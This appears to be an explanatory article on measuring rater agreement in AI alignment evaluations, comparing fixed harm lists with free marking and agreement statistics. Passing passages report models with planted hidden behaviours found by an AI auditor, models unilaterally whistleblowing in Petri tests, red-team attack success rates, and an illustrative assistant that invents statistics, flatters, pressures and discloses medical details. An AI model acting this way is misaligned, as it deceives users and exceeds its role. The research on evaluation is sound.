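# Evaluating AI alignment when raters disagree about what to assess

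## What raters choose when they evaluate a model

AI alignment is the match between how a system behaves and what the people who build it, use it or are affected by it want from it. Developers and outside researchers check for it largely by collecting a model's replies, conversations or actions and having raters (also called annotators) judge them. Raters can be people or other models, and their judgments go into published safety scores and the training of later models.

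Every judgment a rater makes about a model has a unit and a score. The unit is what the rater judges, which may be a passage of text, a harm, a way of framing an issue, or a pattern of behaviour. The score is the rating the rater gives that unit, usually for how serious it is.

Many evaluations choose in advance which units raters will judge. In DICES, a dataset of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot, raters looked at the chatbot's last reply and said whether it was unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, 173 raters took part and each question drew about 72 answers. DICES is close to a fixed list, a design in which every rater judges the same units, chosen beforehand by somebody else. The only difference is that a typical reply in DICES went to some of the raters rather than all of them. Raters could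 still give the same answer for different reasons, because "any reason" covered harmful content, bias and misinformation together. For example, one rater could answer yes because of a slur and another because of a false claim.

In free marking, raters choose the units themselves, following an instruction such as "flag anything that concerns you". *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of a mark in text, which gives the start and end of the passage, a category, and optionally a reason. In one of its examples, a headline about a study that finds driving more efficient than biking gets the category "appeal to authority". The researchers set the categories in that design, and the rater decides only where to mark and how often. In other designs, raters also come up with the categories.

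Research on toxic language has used both fixed questions and free marking on the same texts. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators judged whether texts were toxic and later highlighted the toxic words. Agreement was 0.56 for the judgment and 0.55 for the highlighting, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These similar scores are only weak evidence that free marking is as consistent as a fixed question, because only three of the six annotators were still available for the highlighting and its agreement measure gave partial credit for overlap. Raters who answer yes to a fixed question also cannot always point to something specific in the text that corresponds to their answer. In the two datasets that *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) covers, 6.1% and 1.8% of the toxic texts contain no highlighted words, either because the annotators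 could not agree on which words were toxic or because the toxicity lay in what the whole text implied.

### Harms, framings and behaviours

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students to look for harms in the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and received 164 reports. One student thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" were fine until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people" and seeing that the quality was much worse. A fixed list would have caught this only if its author had thought to compare those two prompts. Although the students could choose what to look for, they concentrated on race and gender, which accounted for 76 and 65 of the 205 tags for the group affected. No report combined, for example, education with disability.

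A frame is the angle from which a text presents its subject, such as migration as an economic or security question. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026), ten annotators each chose a frame for the same news texts, and they chose between three and six different frames for each text. On some texts, seven of the ten chose the frame already recorded in the dataset, and on another text nobody did. The annotators also assessed a language model's reasoning about the frames, so the results do not cleanly show how unaided readers differ, and ten people is a small group.

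An audit is an open-ended search of a model for concerning behaviour that ends in a verdict or report. The auditor may itself be a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them and name ten candidate behaviours in each run. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs and a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60. When the agent also had summaries of test conversations from Petri, an open-source auditing tool that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, it identified the deference in 41 runs but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37. The overall success rates, 35.5% with chat access alone and 30.9% with the summaries, barely reflect how differently the two set-ups searched. Sheshadri and colleagues could count the misses because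 they had planted the behaviours, whereas auditors of an ordinary model have no list of its hidden behaviours to check against.

### Three raters, one transcript

The same thing can happen with only three raters and one transcript. Suppose that raters A, B and C read the transcript of a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. Each flags whatever seems concerning and scores it for severity from 1 (slight) to 5 (grave).

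| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | 4 | 2 | – |
| Flattery | 2 | – | – |
| Disclosed medical detail | – | 5 | 3 |
| Pressuring tone | – | – | 3 |
| **Total severity** | **6** | **7** | **6** |

No two raters marked the same pair of units, and no unit received marks from all three. On the two units that two raters marked, their scores differ by two points. The bottom row alone makes the raters appear to nearly agree.

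Each dash in the table means that a rater did not mark a unit that another rater marked. The dashes are ambiguous, since Rater A, for example, may have noticed the medical detail and thought it harmless, or may have missed it.

### What the disagreement is about

B and C think the medical detail belongs on the list of concerns, and A, for whatever reason, did not put it there, so they disagree over whether it is a unit at all. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) allowed for this kind of disagreement in *SAFE-Teen*, a test of how safely chatbots talk with teenagers about mental health. Clinicians reviewing simulated conversations first decided which of 22 safety criteria applied, then rated whether the chatbot met, partly met or missed each one. Three clinicians read each of 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mock and colleagues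 attribute the shortfall to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies. It is also partly because the criterion did not apply in most of the 658 pairings of a conversation with a criterion, which gave the clinicians many more chances to differ over relevance than over the quality of a reply.

Raters can also agree on every fact in a transcript and still disagree about what to flag. When Anthropic ran Petri on a range of models, some tried on their own initiative to report apparent wrongdoing inside a fictional organisation, sometimes when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic thinks such whistleblowing could in principle prevent serious harm but is generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of the situation. A rater who put more weight on preventing harm could read the same transcript and flag nothing.

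Raters can also disagree over where a unit begins and ends, or what to call it. The annotators in *MisSpans* (2026), who marked false passages in fake news, mostly found the same pieces of misinformation but did not always highlight the same words. Sometimes one annotator marked a long passage where another marked several short ones, and both choices were often defensible. This matters because a rater who splits passages produces more units and, if each unit gets a severity score, a higher total. Both kinds of disagreement appear in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), where annotators looking for unsupported claims in scientific papers sometimes marked the same issue at different lengths, and sometimes one of them marked nothing.

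Raters can also disagree about which category to assign. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) separates finding errors in machine-written text from categorising them. In one example, a sports report credits player A with two points when A scored one and player B scored two. Either the number or the player is wrong, depending on which word one would correct. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) measures agreement on whether a sentence framed its subject in terms of time separately from agreement on which of eight frames it used. The researchers had started with "momentum" and "cyclicity" as distinct frames, but merged them into "continuity" after annotators pointed out that "continuity" covered both.

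In the transcript, the flattery A marked and the pressuring tone C marked might both come from one sentence, such as "someone as sharp as you shouldn't need to think it over". An analyst would then have to decide whether A and C had marked one unit under two names or two units in the same sentence. This decision is called matching, and the count of agreements depends on it.

The remaining disagreement is over the score. A and B both marked the invented statistic, but A gave it a 4 and B gave it a 2. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of disagreement under conditions that should favour agreement. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same 360 chatbot replies to mental health prompts. Their reliability coefficients ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and gaps between raters reached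 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Differences in what they read can't explain this, but a whole reply contains many things to judge, and interviews found that the psychiatrists had different priorities, one putting safety first and another the user's engagement. Some of the apparent disagreement over scores may therefore be about which feature of the reply to score.

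### Why Cohen's kappa needs the same items from every rater

Agreement statistics measure how far raters agree beyond what luck would produce. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 replies safe and 10 unsafe. If they handed out those labels blindly, they would still match on about 82 replies, 81 that both called safe and one that both called unsafe. A raw agreement of 82% would then be worth nothing. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the earliest and most common measures for sorting items into categories, takes the luck out:

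kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters in fact match on 91 replies, they have covered half the distance from 82 to 100, and kappa is 0.5.

Kappa requires a label from both raters for every item and a known total number of items. Both are available when raters work from a fixed list, but neither is when they mark freely, which is why Kasner and colleagues rule out kappa for their own comparison. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) has the same problem because its annotators chose the passages and labels freely, so there was no predefined set of shared passages on which to compare them.

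If an analyst calculates kappa anyway, the result for raters A and B depends on how many unmarked items the analyst chooses to count. Suppose the analyst counts only the four concerns that somebody marked. A and B agree on two of them, since both marked the invented statistic and neither marked the pressuring tone. Each rater marked two of the four, so chance alone would also give two agreements, and kappa is 0. If the analyst instead divides the transcript into 20 passages, with each concern in a separate passage, the same marks give 18 agreements. Chance alone would give 16.4, so kappa is 0.44. Both calculations also treat every unmarked item as one the rater judged harmless, though A may never have made that judgment. Researchers have devised other coefficients for free marking, some of which use the position of each mark in the text.

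### Where the judgments go

An automated judge is a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. Mock and colleagues chose theirs, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by comparing its ratings with the clinicians' on the 30 shared conversations, and then used it to score 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Where most clinicians agreed on how to rate a conversation on a criterion, the judge matched them 91% of the time. Most of these matches were agreements that the criterion did not apply. The judge and the clinicians' majority both rated the chatbot's handling in only 58 pairings of a conversation with a criterion. The judge also assessed the 22 criteria one at a time, so it would not count a harm that none of them covered.

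Audits fix less in advance, but people still make choices before the search begins. Researchers who use Petri write short instructions for the situations they want to explore. An auditor model acts these out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dimensions, such as deception, so that people can read the most worrying ones. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the limits of Petri's results in their test to its default instructions, which mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and were not meant to cover every kind of concerning behaviour.

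A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train another model. In a common arrangement described by Jafari and colleagues, people compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns from their preferences, and developers average out any disagreement. Suppose a developer shows A, B and C two revisions of the transcript, one without the flattery and one without the medical detail, and each rater prefers the revision with the lower total severity by their own marks. Removing the flattery lowers A's total from 6 to 4 and doesn't change the others'. Removing the medical detail lowers B's from 7 to 2 and C's from 6 to 3, and doesn't change A's. The vote is two to one against the disclosure, so the reward model learns to penalise it. If C had also passed over the medical detail, C would have had no preference and the vote would have been tied,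 even though nobody had changed their mind about how serious such a disclosure is.

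## Deciding who names the things to be judged

The two-to-one vote against disclosing the medical detail depended on C happening to notice it. The developer could have avoided relying on chance by asking all three raters about the detail, but only after realising that it was worth asking about. Somebody has to notice such details, and evaluation designers can divide that work in four ways.

With a fixed list, the designer asks A, B and C to score the transcript for, say, accuracy and privacy. Free marking produced the six marks in the table. The designer can follow it with a second round in which every rater judges all four concerns, which fills in the six dashes. Or the designer can leave the dashes and have each rater finish by giving the transcript one overall score.

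### Fixed lists and who writes them

Answers to a fixed list are easy to analyse, since nobody has to match one rater's marks to another's and kappa applies. Most of the work goes into writing the list. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) put unusual effort into the list they used to test how language models treat people with disabilities. They began without any list of harms. Red teamers, who deliberately provoke models into failing, tried out several models, and more than 100 people with disabilities described their own experiences in five one-hour online workshops. Five working sessions then turned these failures into 12 categories, including pity, erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and advice that could cause physical injury. Contributors with disabilities could veto any category they did not find meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

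The resulting list covers harms that an outside author could easily have missed. In one test prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough answer looks helpful but worsens the anxiety. Two automated classifiers for offensive content flagged only 1% and 2% of the replies that the annotators judged harmful. However, the workshops probably left out most disabled people without a job, because Kim and colleagues recruited participants through an employee network.

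For these categories, Kim and colleagues wrote 175 prompts and collected 525 replies from three models. Four annotators with experience of disability, including some of the study's authors, rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the same order. This suggests that they differed in how strict they were, not in which harms they thought worse. But the study also found that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

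The annotators agreed much less about the replies. Two of them labelled each reply harmful or safe, and their average kappa was 0.31. They disagreed on 143 of the 525 replies, or 27%. Agreement was lowest for pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues argue that the guidelines were clear enough, since annotators agreed elsewhere when using them, and that disabled people themselves dispute what counts as pity or erasure. The near-identical ranking is of little use for predicting which replies are harmful, because a prompt's severity explained only about 1% of the variation in whether models answered it harmfully.

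A fifth rater settled the 143 disputes, calling 57 of the replies harmful and 86 safe. This raised the harm rate from 17.5% among the replies on which both annotators agreed to 23.6% among all 525. The rate would have been 12.8% if the fifth rater had called every disputed reply safe and 40% if they had called every one harmful, so it depended heavily on one person's judgment. That person had expertise in red teaming but no experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category, so 23.6% may be too low. The three models ranked in the same order with and without the disputed replies.

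### What a list leaves out

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters scored each image for harm and chose reasons from a list that offered violence, sexual content, stereotypes and "other". They could also comment freely, and many of their 5,372 comments raised concerns that the list did not cover. Some raters found distorted faces disturbing. Others objected to the request behind a harmless picture, or thought an image worse because it did not match the request. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, sometimes about images they had classed as harmless.

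The "other" option did not solve the problem. The researchers asked raters who chose it to explain why, but only 13% of those choices came with a comment, compared with 18% for images that raters called harmless. The comments are also an uneven sample, since a third of the raters never left one and 14% left more than 20 each. Wang and colleagues recommend using comments alongside lists based on a company's safety policy.

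Lists can narrow what professionals look for, too. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test or moderate generative AI. One belonged to a team of four that oversaw AI-written comments on a social media platform. Each member was responsible for a set of keywords, and the team discussed only the assigned keywords. Presumably nobody was responsible for a harmful comment that contained none of the keywords.

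This affects how to read agreement figures, because a fixed list raises agreement partly by preventing raters from reporting concerns its designer did not foresee. In the transcript, only A marked the flattery and only C marked the pressuring tone, so two of the four concerns were each reported by a single rater. If the list covers only accuracy and privacy, each remaining concern is reported by two raters. Agreement rises although the raters' views are no closer, and the designer no longer hears about the flattery or the pressuring tone.

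Raters can be consistent about units that someone else has chosen. In *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion*, Ceccaldi, Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues (2019) cut videos of group discussions into clips by three different methods and had 99 people rate how well each group held together. Agreement was excellent by the usual standard with all three methods. However, they measured the reliability of the average of many raters, which is steadier than any one rater's scores, and they did not let raters choose the clips for comparison. In *DisaBench*, two annotators given a carefully prepared list still disagreed about more than a quarter of the replies.

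A fixed list is the best choice when the designer already knows which harms matter and needs to measure how often they occur, especially if other people will repeat the test.

### Free marking and its blind spots

Free marking takes less work to set up but more to analyse. Someone has to match the raters' marks, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that measuring agreement requires special methods, because raters decide both whether there is a unit and where it ends. Free marking also lets raters report harms that nobody foresaw. The students in *WeAudit* could do this, though they mostly looked at race and gender.

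Red teamers also tend to concentrate on familiar or easy targets. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to spread them out with structured instructions. A program assembled each task from up to five settings: the safety rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations, which Weidinger and colleagues compared with those from two earlier exercises that had given more open instructions. The *STAR* conversations dealt mainly with the intended subjects, such as gender stereotypes and racial bias, but were no more tightly clustered than the earlier ones, which clustered in areas such as malicious requests and personal data. Open instructions had therefore not produced wider coverage, although the comparison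 used existing datasets rather than a controlled experiment.

*STAR* also handled disagreements differently from *DisaBench*. When two annotators were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third read their explanations and added a judgment, and the researchers kept all three judgments. For conversations that targeted a demographic group, the third annotator came from that group, as the first two usually did. The matching probably affected the results, because annotators from the targeted group judged the hate speech rule broken in 50% of cases and other annotators in 41%.

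*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how far instructions determine what red teamers find. The researchers reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, with instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to long lists of defined harms. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to vary which harms they named and how precisely, and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, only slightly less than changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31.

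Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). These two results are less certain, because the sets of instructions also differed in other ways that could explain them. Human red teamers may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. Still, if an exercise finds few harms of some kind, its instructions may be as much the reason as the model. Feffer and colleagues advise researchers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, along with the results.

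Free marking is most useful early on, when designers want to know what can go wrong with a new kind of system. It is a poor way to show that a model doesn't cause a particular harm, because the raters may not have looked for it.

### Adding a second round

Researchers have tested free marking most thoroughly on machine translation. In the standard expert method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks each error in a translation, assigns it to a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and rates it minor or major. Translation errors are probably less open to dispute than harms, but even professional translators miss many of them.

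Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators texts that already had marks on them, which they could delete, change or add to. When the marks came from another translator, they deleted 21–25% of them and added new marks equal to 55–59% of the original number. Other translators reviewed their own marks without knowing whose they were. They deleted only about 10% but added 30–41%, which means many of the gaps in their first attempt were oversights. After the extra pass, different translators' marks also agreed somewhat more. In one comparison of Chinese–English translations, the overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

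In that experiment, one person reviewed each set of marks. A full second round, in which every rater judges every pooled unit, takes more work, and the work grows with both the number of raters and the number of concerns. For the transcript, it would double the judgments from six to twelve. It also can't reveal a harm that everyone missed in the first round, unless raters are still allowed to add new marks.

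Raters may also accept a mark simply because it is there. Riley and colleagues planted false marks in some of the texts. The translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one translator left 79% unchanged.

A language model can provide the first set of marks more cheaply. Translators who started from a model's marks generally came closer to the double-checked human marks than translators who started from nothing, and they took slightly less time. They still added about 1.7 to 2 marks for every one the model had made.

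The two rounds can use different raters. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest using many people to find errors, because each will overlook some, and a smaller trained group to categorise them. When the finders disagree about whether something is an error, the designer can keep every mark and let the second group reject the mistaken ones. The categories can come from existing theory or from sorting the errors the first group found.

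A second round is worth running when the set of texts is small and missing a harm would have serious consequences. It can also help explain disagreement, because raters have to judge units they had passed over.

### Adding one overall score

In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced a simpler alternative to MQM. Raters still mark each error as minor or major, but they don't assign it a category. They mark all the errors before giving the passage an overall score from 0 to 100, so that they have every error in view when they choose the score.

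The researchers tested ESA on English–German translations by 12 systems and a human translator, and compared the results with an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation. ESA ranked 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translators in the same order as that evaluation, and a new round of MQM with different experts did equally well. The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per passage and the typical MQM expert took 49, so ESA took 32% less time. The difference is 23% when the median is taken over all the passages together. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour as the ESA raters, who can be ordinary translators or bilingual speakers.

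The researchers computed scores from the ESA marks alone, using the usual MQM formula, which deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The resulting ranking of systems was further from the yardstick than the ranking by overall score. For single passages, these scores also matched the yardstick less well than the overall scores did, with a correlation of 0.170 instead of 0.227 for one group of raters and 0.236 instead of 0.250 for another.

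Part of the trouble is that the formula penalises long texts. A passage with two major errors loses 10 points, and two copies of the same passage lose 20, although the translation is no worse. Raters also respond to problems that they do not mark. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA raters marked the random words only 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower overall score in 86% of cases. Raters of the transcript could also be responding to problems they did not mark. A and C both have a severity total of 6, but an overall score would show if C thought the conversation much worse than A did.

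More recent results are less clear-cut. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, counted how many groups of English–Russian translation systems each kind of score could reliably tell apart. They used the original ESA ratings, new ESA ratings by better-qualified people, and ratings by professional translators under a more detailed protocol. Scores from marks separated more groups than overall scores in the original ratings (four against two) and in the professionals' ratings (eight against seven), but fewer in the new ESA ratings (five against six). This does not overturn the earlier finding, because a score can tell more systems apart without ranking them correctly. The choice of score can still affect the ranking, so it makes sense to report both. The professionals, for example, placed the human translation narrowly first by overall score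 but third by marks.

ESA remains in use, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) adapts its guidelines into a prompt for automated judges. ESA's main drawback is that the overall score doesn't show which concern lowered it, and the marks show this only partly because they have no categories. Marks with an overall score work best when the designer wants to rank systems and doesn't need a breakdown by type of problem.

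### Comparing models without a shared list

Supporters of fixed lists can reply that without one, nobody can compare results across models. If raters flag 12 concerns in one model and 8 in another, the first model may be worse or its raters may have been more observant. Differences between raters can be large. In Popov and colleagues' translation study, the better-qualified ESA raters found 3.34 errors per passage, while the original raters had found 0.65 in the same translations under almost identical instructions. Weidinger and colleagues argue that similar structured instructions make red teaming exercises easier to compare, and Feffer and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable.

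The objection is sound when different raters judge different models. It is weaker when the same group judges all of them, as in the ESA test, because a strict or observant group affects every model's result. That arrangement fails when a developer wants to compare this year's model with next year's but can't bring back the same raters. A list helps in that case, but it does not guarantee comparable results by itself, as the fifth rater's influence on the harm rate in *DisaBench* shows.

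Designers can also use free marking to write the list. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they let people with disabilities describe harms in their own words before settling on categories. In the small example, designers would use the marks from A, B and C to put flattery and pressure on the list alongside accuracy and privacy, and raters could check every later version of the assistant for all four. Free comments like those Wang and colleagues collected would then help show when the list needed updating.

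### Choosing a design

The choice depends mostly on how well the designer already knows what could go wrong and whether anyone will need to repeat the test with other raters.

| Design | Main cost | What it can find | What it cannot find | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Writing the list, ideally with the people affected | How often known harms occur | Harms its author did not foresee | The harms are known and others will repeat the test |
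| Free marking | Matching the marks afterwards | Unforeseen harms | Whether an unmarked harm is absent, overlooked or acceptable to the rater | The system is new and the aim is to discover what can go wrong |
| Free marking, then a second round | More judgments from every rater | Each rater's view of every harm that anyone marked | Harms that everyone missed, unless raters can add marks | There are few texts and a missed harm would be costly |
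| Free marking, plus one overall score | One extra judgment per text | Which systems raters think better overall, including problems they did not mark | Which concern lowered the score | The aim is to rank systems and the same raters can judge them all |

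## Measuring agreement when raters mark different things

Free marking produces a separate list of marks from each rater. To measure agreement, the analyst first matches the marks, deciding which ones refer to the same unit. The analyst then measures agreement on units, or how far the raters picked out the same things. Finally, the analyst measures agreement on scores, using only the matched units because no other unit has a score from both raters.

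Analysts should report agreement on whether something is present separately from agreement on what type it is, because one can be high while the other is close to zero. In *Detecting and Understanding Moral Biases in News* (Shahid, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2020), three students looked for moral frames, such as harm or cheating, in 400 news articles. They first decided whether a sentence or article had a moral frame, and then which of ten types it was. Their agreement on the first question was no better than chance for sentences (−0.03) and barely better for whole articles (0.05). Where at least two students agreed that there was a frame, agreement on its type was 0.85 for sentences and 0.84 for articles. Averaging the two results would have suggested middling agreement on both questions. However, the high figures come from little text, since fewer than 3% of the sentences had a moral frame.

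In the transcript, the matched units are the invented statistic and the medical detail. The two raters' scores for these differ by an average of 2 points on a five-point scale, but two pairs of scores are far too few to generalise from. With a few hundred matched units, the analyst could use weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for close scores. Kappa works here because both raters have scored every matched unit.

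Replacing each dash with a zero and calculating one coefficient for the whole table would place A five points below B on the medical detail, when A may have missed it. The matched units are also a biased sample, because two people noticed each of those concerns independently, so they are probably the more obvious ones. Raters who score them alike might still differ over subtler concerns.

### Counting shared units

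The simplest measure of agreement on units is any-two agreement, which Hertzum and Jacobsen devised in 2003 for usability testing, where evaluators look for problems in a website or program. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, give the formula:

any-two agreement = units both raters marked / units either rater marked

With more than two raters, the analyst calculates this for every pair and takes the mean.

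Language researchers more often use F1, which comes from the evaluation of search engines. It combines precision and recall. If A's marks serve as the yardstick for B's, precision is the share of B's marks that match one of A's, and recall is the share of A's marks that B also made. F1 is their harmonic mean, and it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × units both marked / (units the first rater marked + units the second rater marked)

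Swapping the raters swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so neither rater has to be right.

| Pair | Both marked | Either marked | Any-two agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.22** | **0.33** |

For any one pair, the two measures contain the same information, since F1 equals twice the any-two figure divided by one plus that figure. An F1 of 0.5, for example, is the same result as an any-two agreement of 0.33. The choice between them therefore matters little as long as readers know which one they are reading.

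Both measures fall when one rater marks much more than the other, even if they never contradict each other. In *Annotating Multiparty Discourse* (Wacholder, Muresan and colleagues, 2014), five graduate students marked the places in some blog discussions where a commenter responded to part of an earlier comment. One student marked about 67 places per discussion and another marked about 109. Even if each of the first student's marks had matched a different one of the second's, F1 would have been only 0.76.

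Precision and recall show how raters' marks differ in such cases, which F1 alone does not. With the first student's marks as the reference and a loose matching rule, the other four had an average recall of 96% and a precision of 67%. They found nearly everything the first student found, but about a third of their own marks matched none of the first student's.

Lewis and Sauro note that nobody has published a standard error for any-two agreement. An analyst with many transcripts can still estimate how much the mean agreement varies by drawing random samples of the transcripts, with replacement, and recalculating the mean for each sample. A single transcript can't be resampled this way, so the 0.22 for A, B and C describes only that transcript.

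### Why unmarked text misleads

Neither measure uses the text that nobody marked, which can be sensible when what raters are looking for is rare. *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure* (Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, 2015) discusses rare categories using an example of 5,000 patients, 5 of whom have a rare disease. If two doctors can't agree on who those 5 are, nobody should trust their diagnoses, however much they agree about the 4,995 healthy patients. Similarly, most harms are rare, and most of a transcript is harmless.

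Suppose two raters each mark 20 words of a text and have 10 of those words in common. F1 is 0.5 however long the text is, but word-by-word kappa rises with the amount of unmarked text, as it did for A and B.

| | 100-word text | 1,000-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Words both marked | 10 | 10 |
| Words only one rater marked | 20 | 20 |
| Words neither marked | 70 | 970 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 98% |
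| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 96.1% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement is the most misleading figure, because it is 98% even though the two raters agreed on only half of what they marked. The rise in kappa is partly legitimate, since two raters are less likely to mark the same ten words by chance in a long text than in a short one. But an analyst who includes a long, harmless set of instructions at the start of the transcript will get a higher kappa from the same marks.

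There is a limit to how far kappa can rise. Let *a* be the number of words both raters marked, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them marked, and *d* the number that neither marked. Then:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When *d* is very large, only the terms that contain it matter, and the formula reduces to 2a / (2a + b + c), which is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) pointed out this limit for tasks such as marking phrases, where nobody can count the things a rater declined to mark. This is a good reason to use F1 in those tasks, because an analyst who knows only that *d* is large can measure agreement without guessing its exact value.

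F1 has the opposite weakness, as it makes no allowance for chance. Two raters who each mark 50 words of a 100-word text at random will share about 25 of them, giving an F1 of about 0.5. If they each mark 20 words of a 1,000-word text at random, their F1 will be about 0.02. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of agreement statistics, proposes rescaling F1 so that 0.5 becomes 0. This corrects for chance only when raters mark about half the text, which is rare in a search for harms. Reporting F1 together with the amount each rater marked is more useful, because readers can then judge how much chance could have contributed.

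Measuring agreement word by word also gives different results from measuring it by whole passages. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* reports both for ten documents, using kappa for words and F1 for passages. For citation format errors, kappa was 0.83 and F1 was 0.49. For weak links between the works cited, kappa was 0.33 and F1 was 0.69, so annotators often found the same weak spot but disagreed about how much text to highlight. Mathet and colleagues add that word-by-word counting cannot distinguish missing a one-word problem from misplacing a boundary by one word.

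### Alpha for unitizing

Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, designed a coefficient for raters who choose their own passages. Like his better-known alpha for fixed items, it starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

To find the observed disagreement between two raters, the analyst lines up their marks along the text and finds every stretch where they differ, either because only one rater marked it or because they gave it different categories. The analyst then squares the length of each stretch, adds up the squares, and divides the total by the length of the text. In an example from Mathet and colleagues, the text is 76 units long and the raters differ on stretches of 10, 5, 8, 5 and 5 units. The squares add up to 239, so the observed disagreement is 239/76, or about 3.145.

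The expected disagreement comes from sliding each rater's passages and gaps past the other's into every possible position and averaging the resulting disagreement. In the example it is 5.286, so alpha is 1 − 3.145/5.286, or 0.405. A companion coefficient measures only whether the categories match where the passages overlap. Its value in the example is 0.74, which suggests that these raters disagreed more about where the passages were than about which categories to give them.

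Squaring the lengths makes long passages count for far more than short ones. If one rater misses a five-letter slur, the total rises by 25. If the rater misses a 200-character passage with a pressuring tone, it rises by 40,000. Splitting a passage also reduces the penalty. A 20-unit passage that the other rater left unmarked adds 400, but the same text marked as four five-unit passages adds only 100. If both raters mark the same 20 units, one as a single passage and the other as two adjacent ones, alpha counts no disagreement.

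Alpha can also fall when raters agree more about position. In one of Mathet and colleagues' examples, two raters use different categories throughout, and alpha drops from 0.107 to −0.287 when their passages line up perfectly. Alpha isn't designed for raters who mark overlapping passages, as they often do when one sentence raises two concerns.

High alpha is hard to reach when raters mark framing, because frames have no clear start or end in a text. For *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), 19 students went through thousands of American news articles and marked passages that suggested any of 15 frames, such as economics, morality or public opinion. Passages could be any length and could overlap. Average alpha was only a little above chance in every case: 0.23 for articles on smoking, 0.16 and 0.20 for two rounds on immigration, and 0.08 for same-sex marriage.

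Card and colleagues call the statistic "overly harsh" for their purposes, and one of their examples supports them. Two students marking a newspaper editorial on immigration agreed completely about which parts used an economic frame. Both also noticed a reference to cultural identity, but one highlighted only "cultural make-up" and the other highlighted a longer phrase that included it. The extra 50 characters added 2,500 to the measured disagreement. The students also differed in more important ways, since one read the first paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion, and only one saw a frame about capacity and resources.

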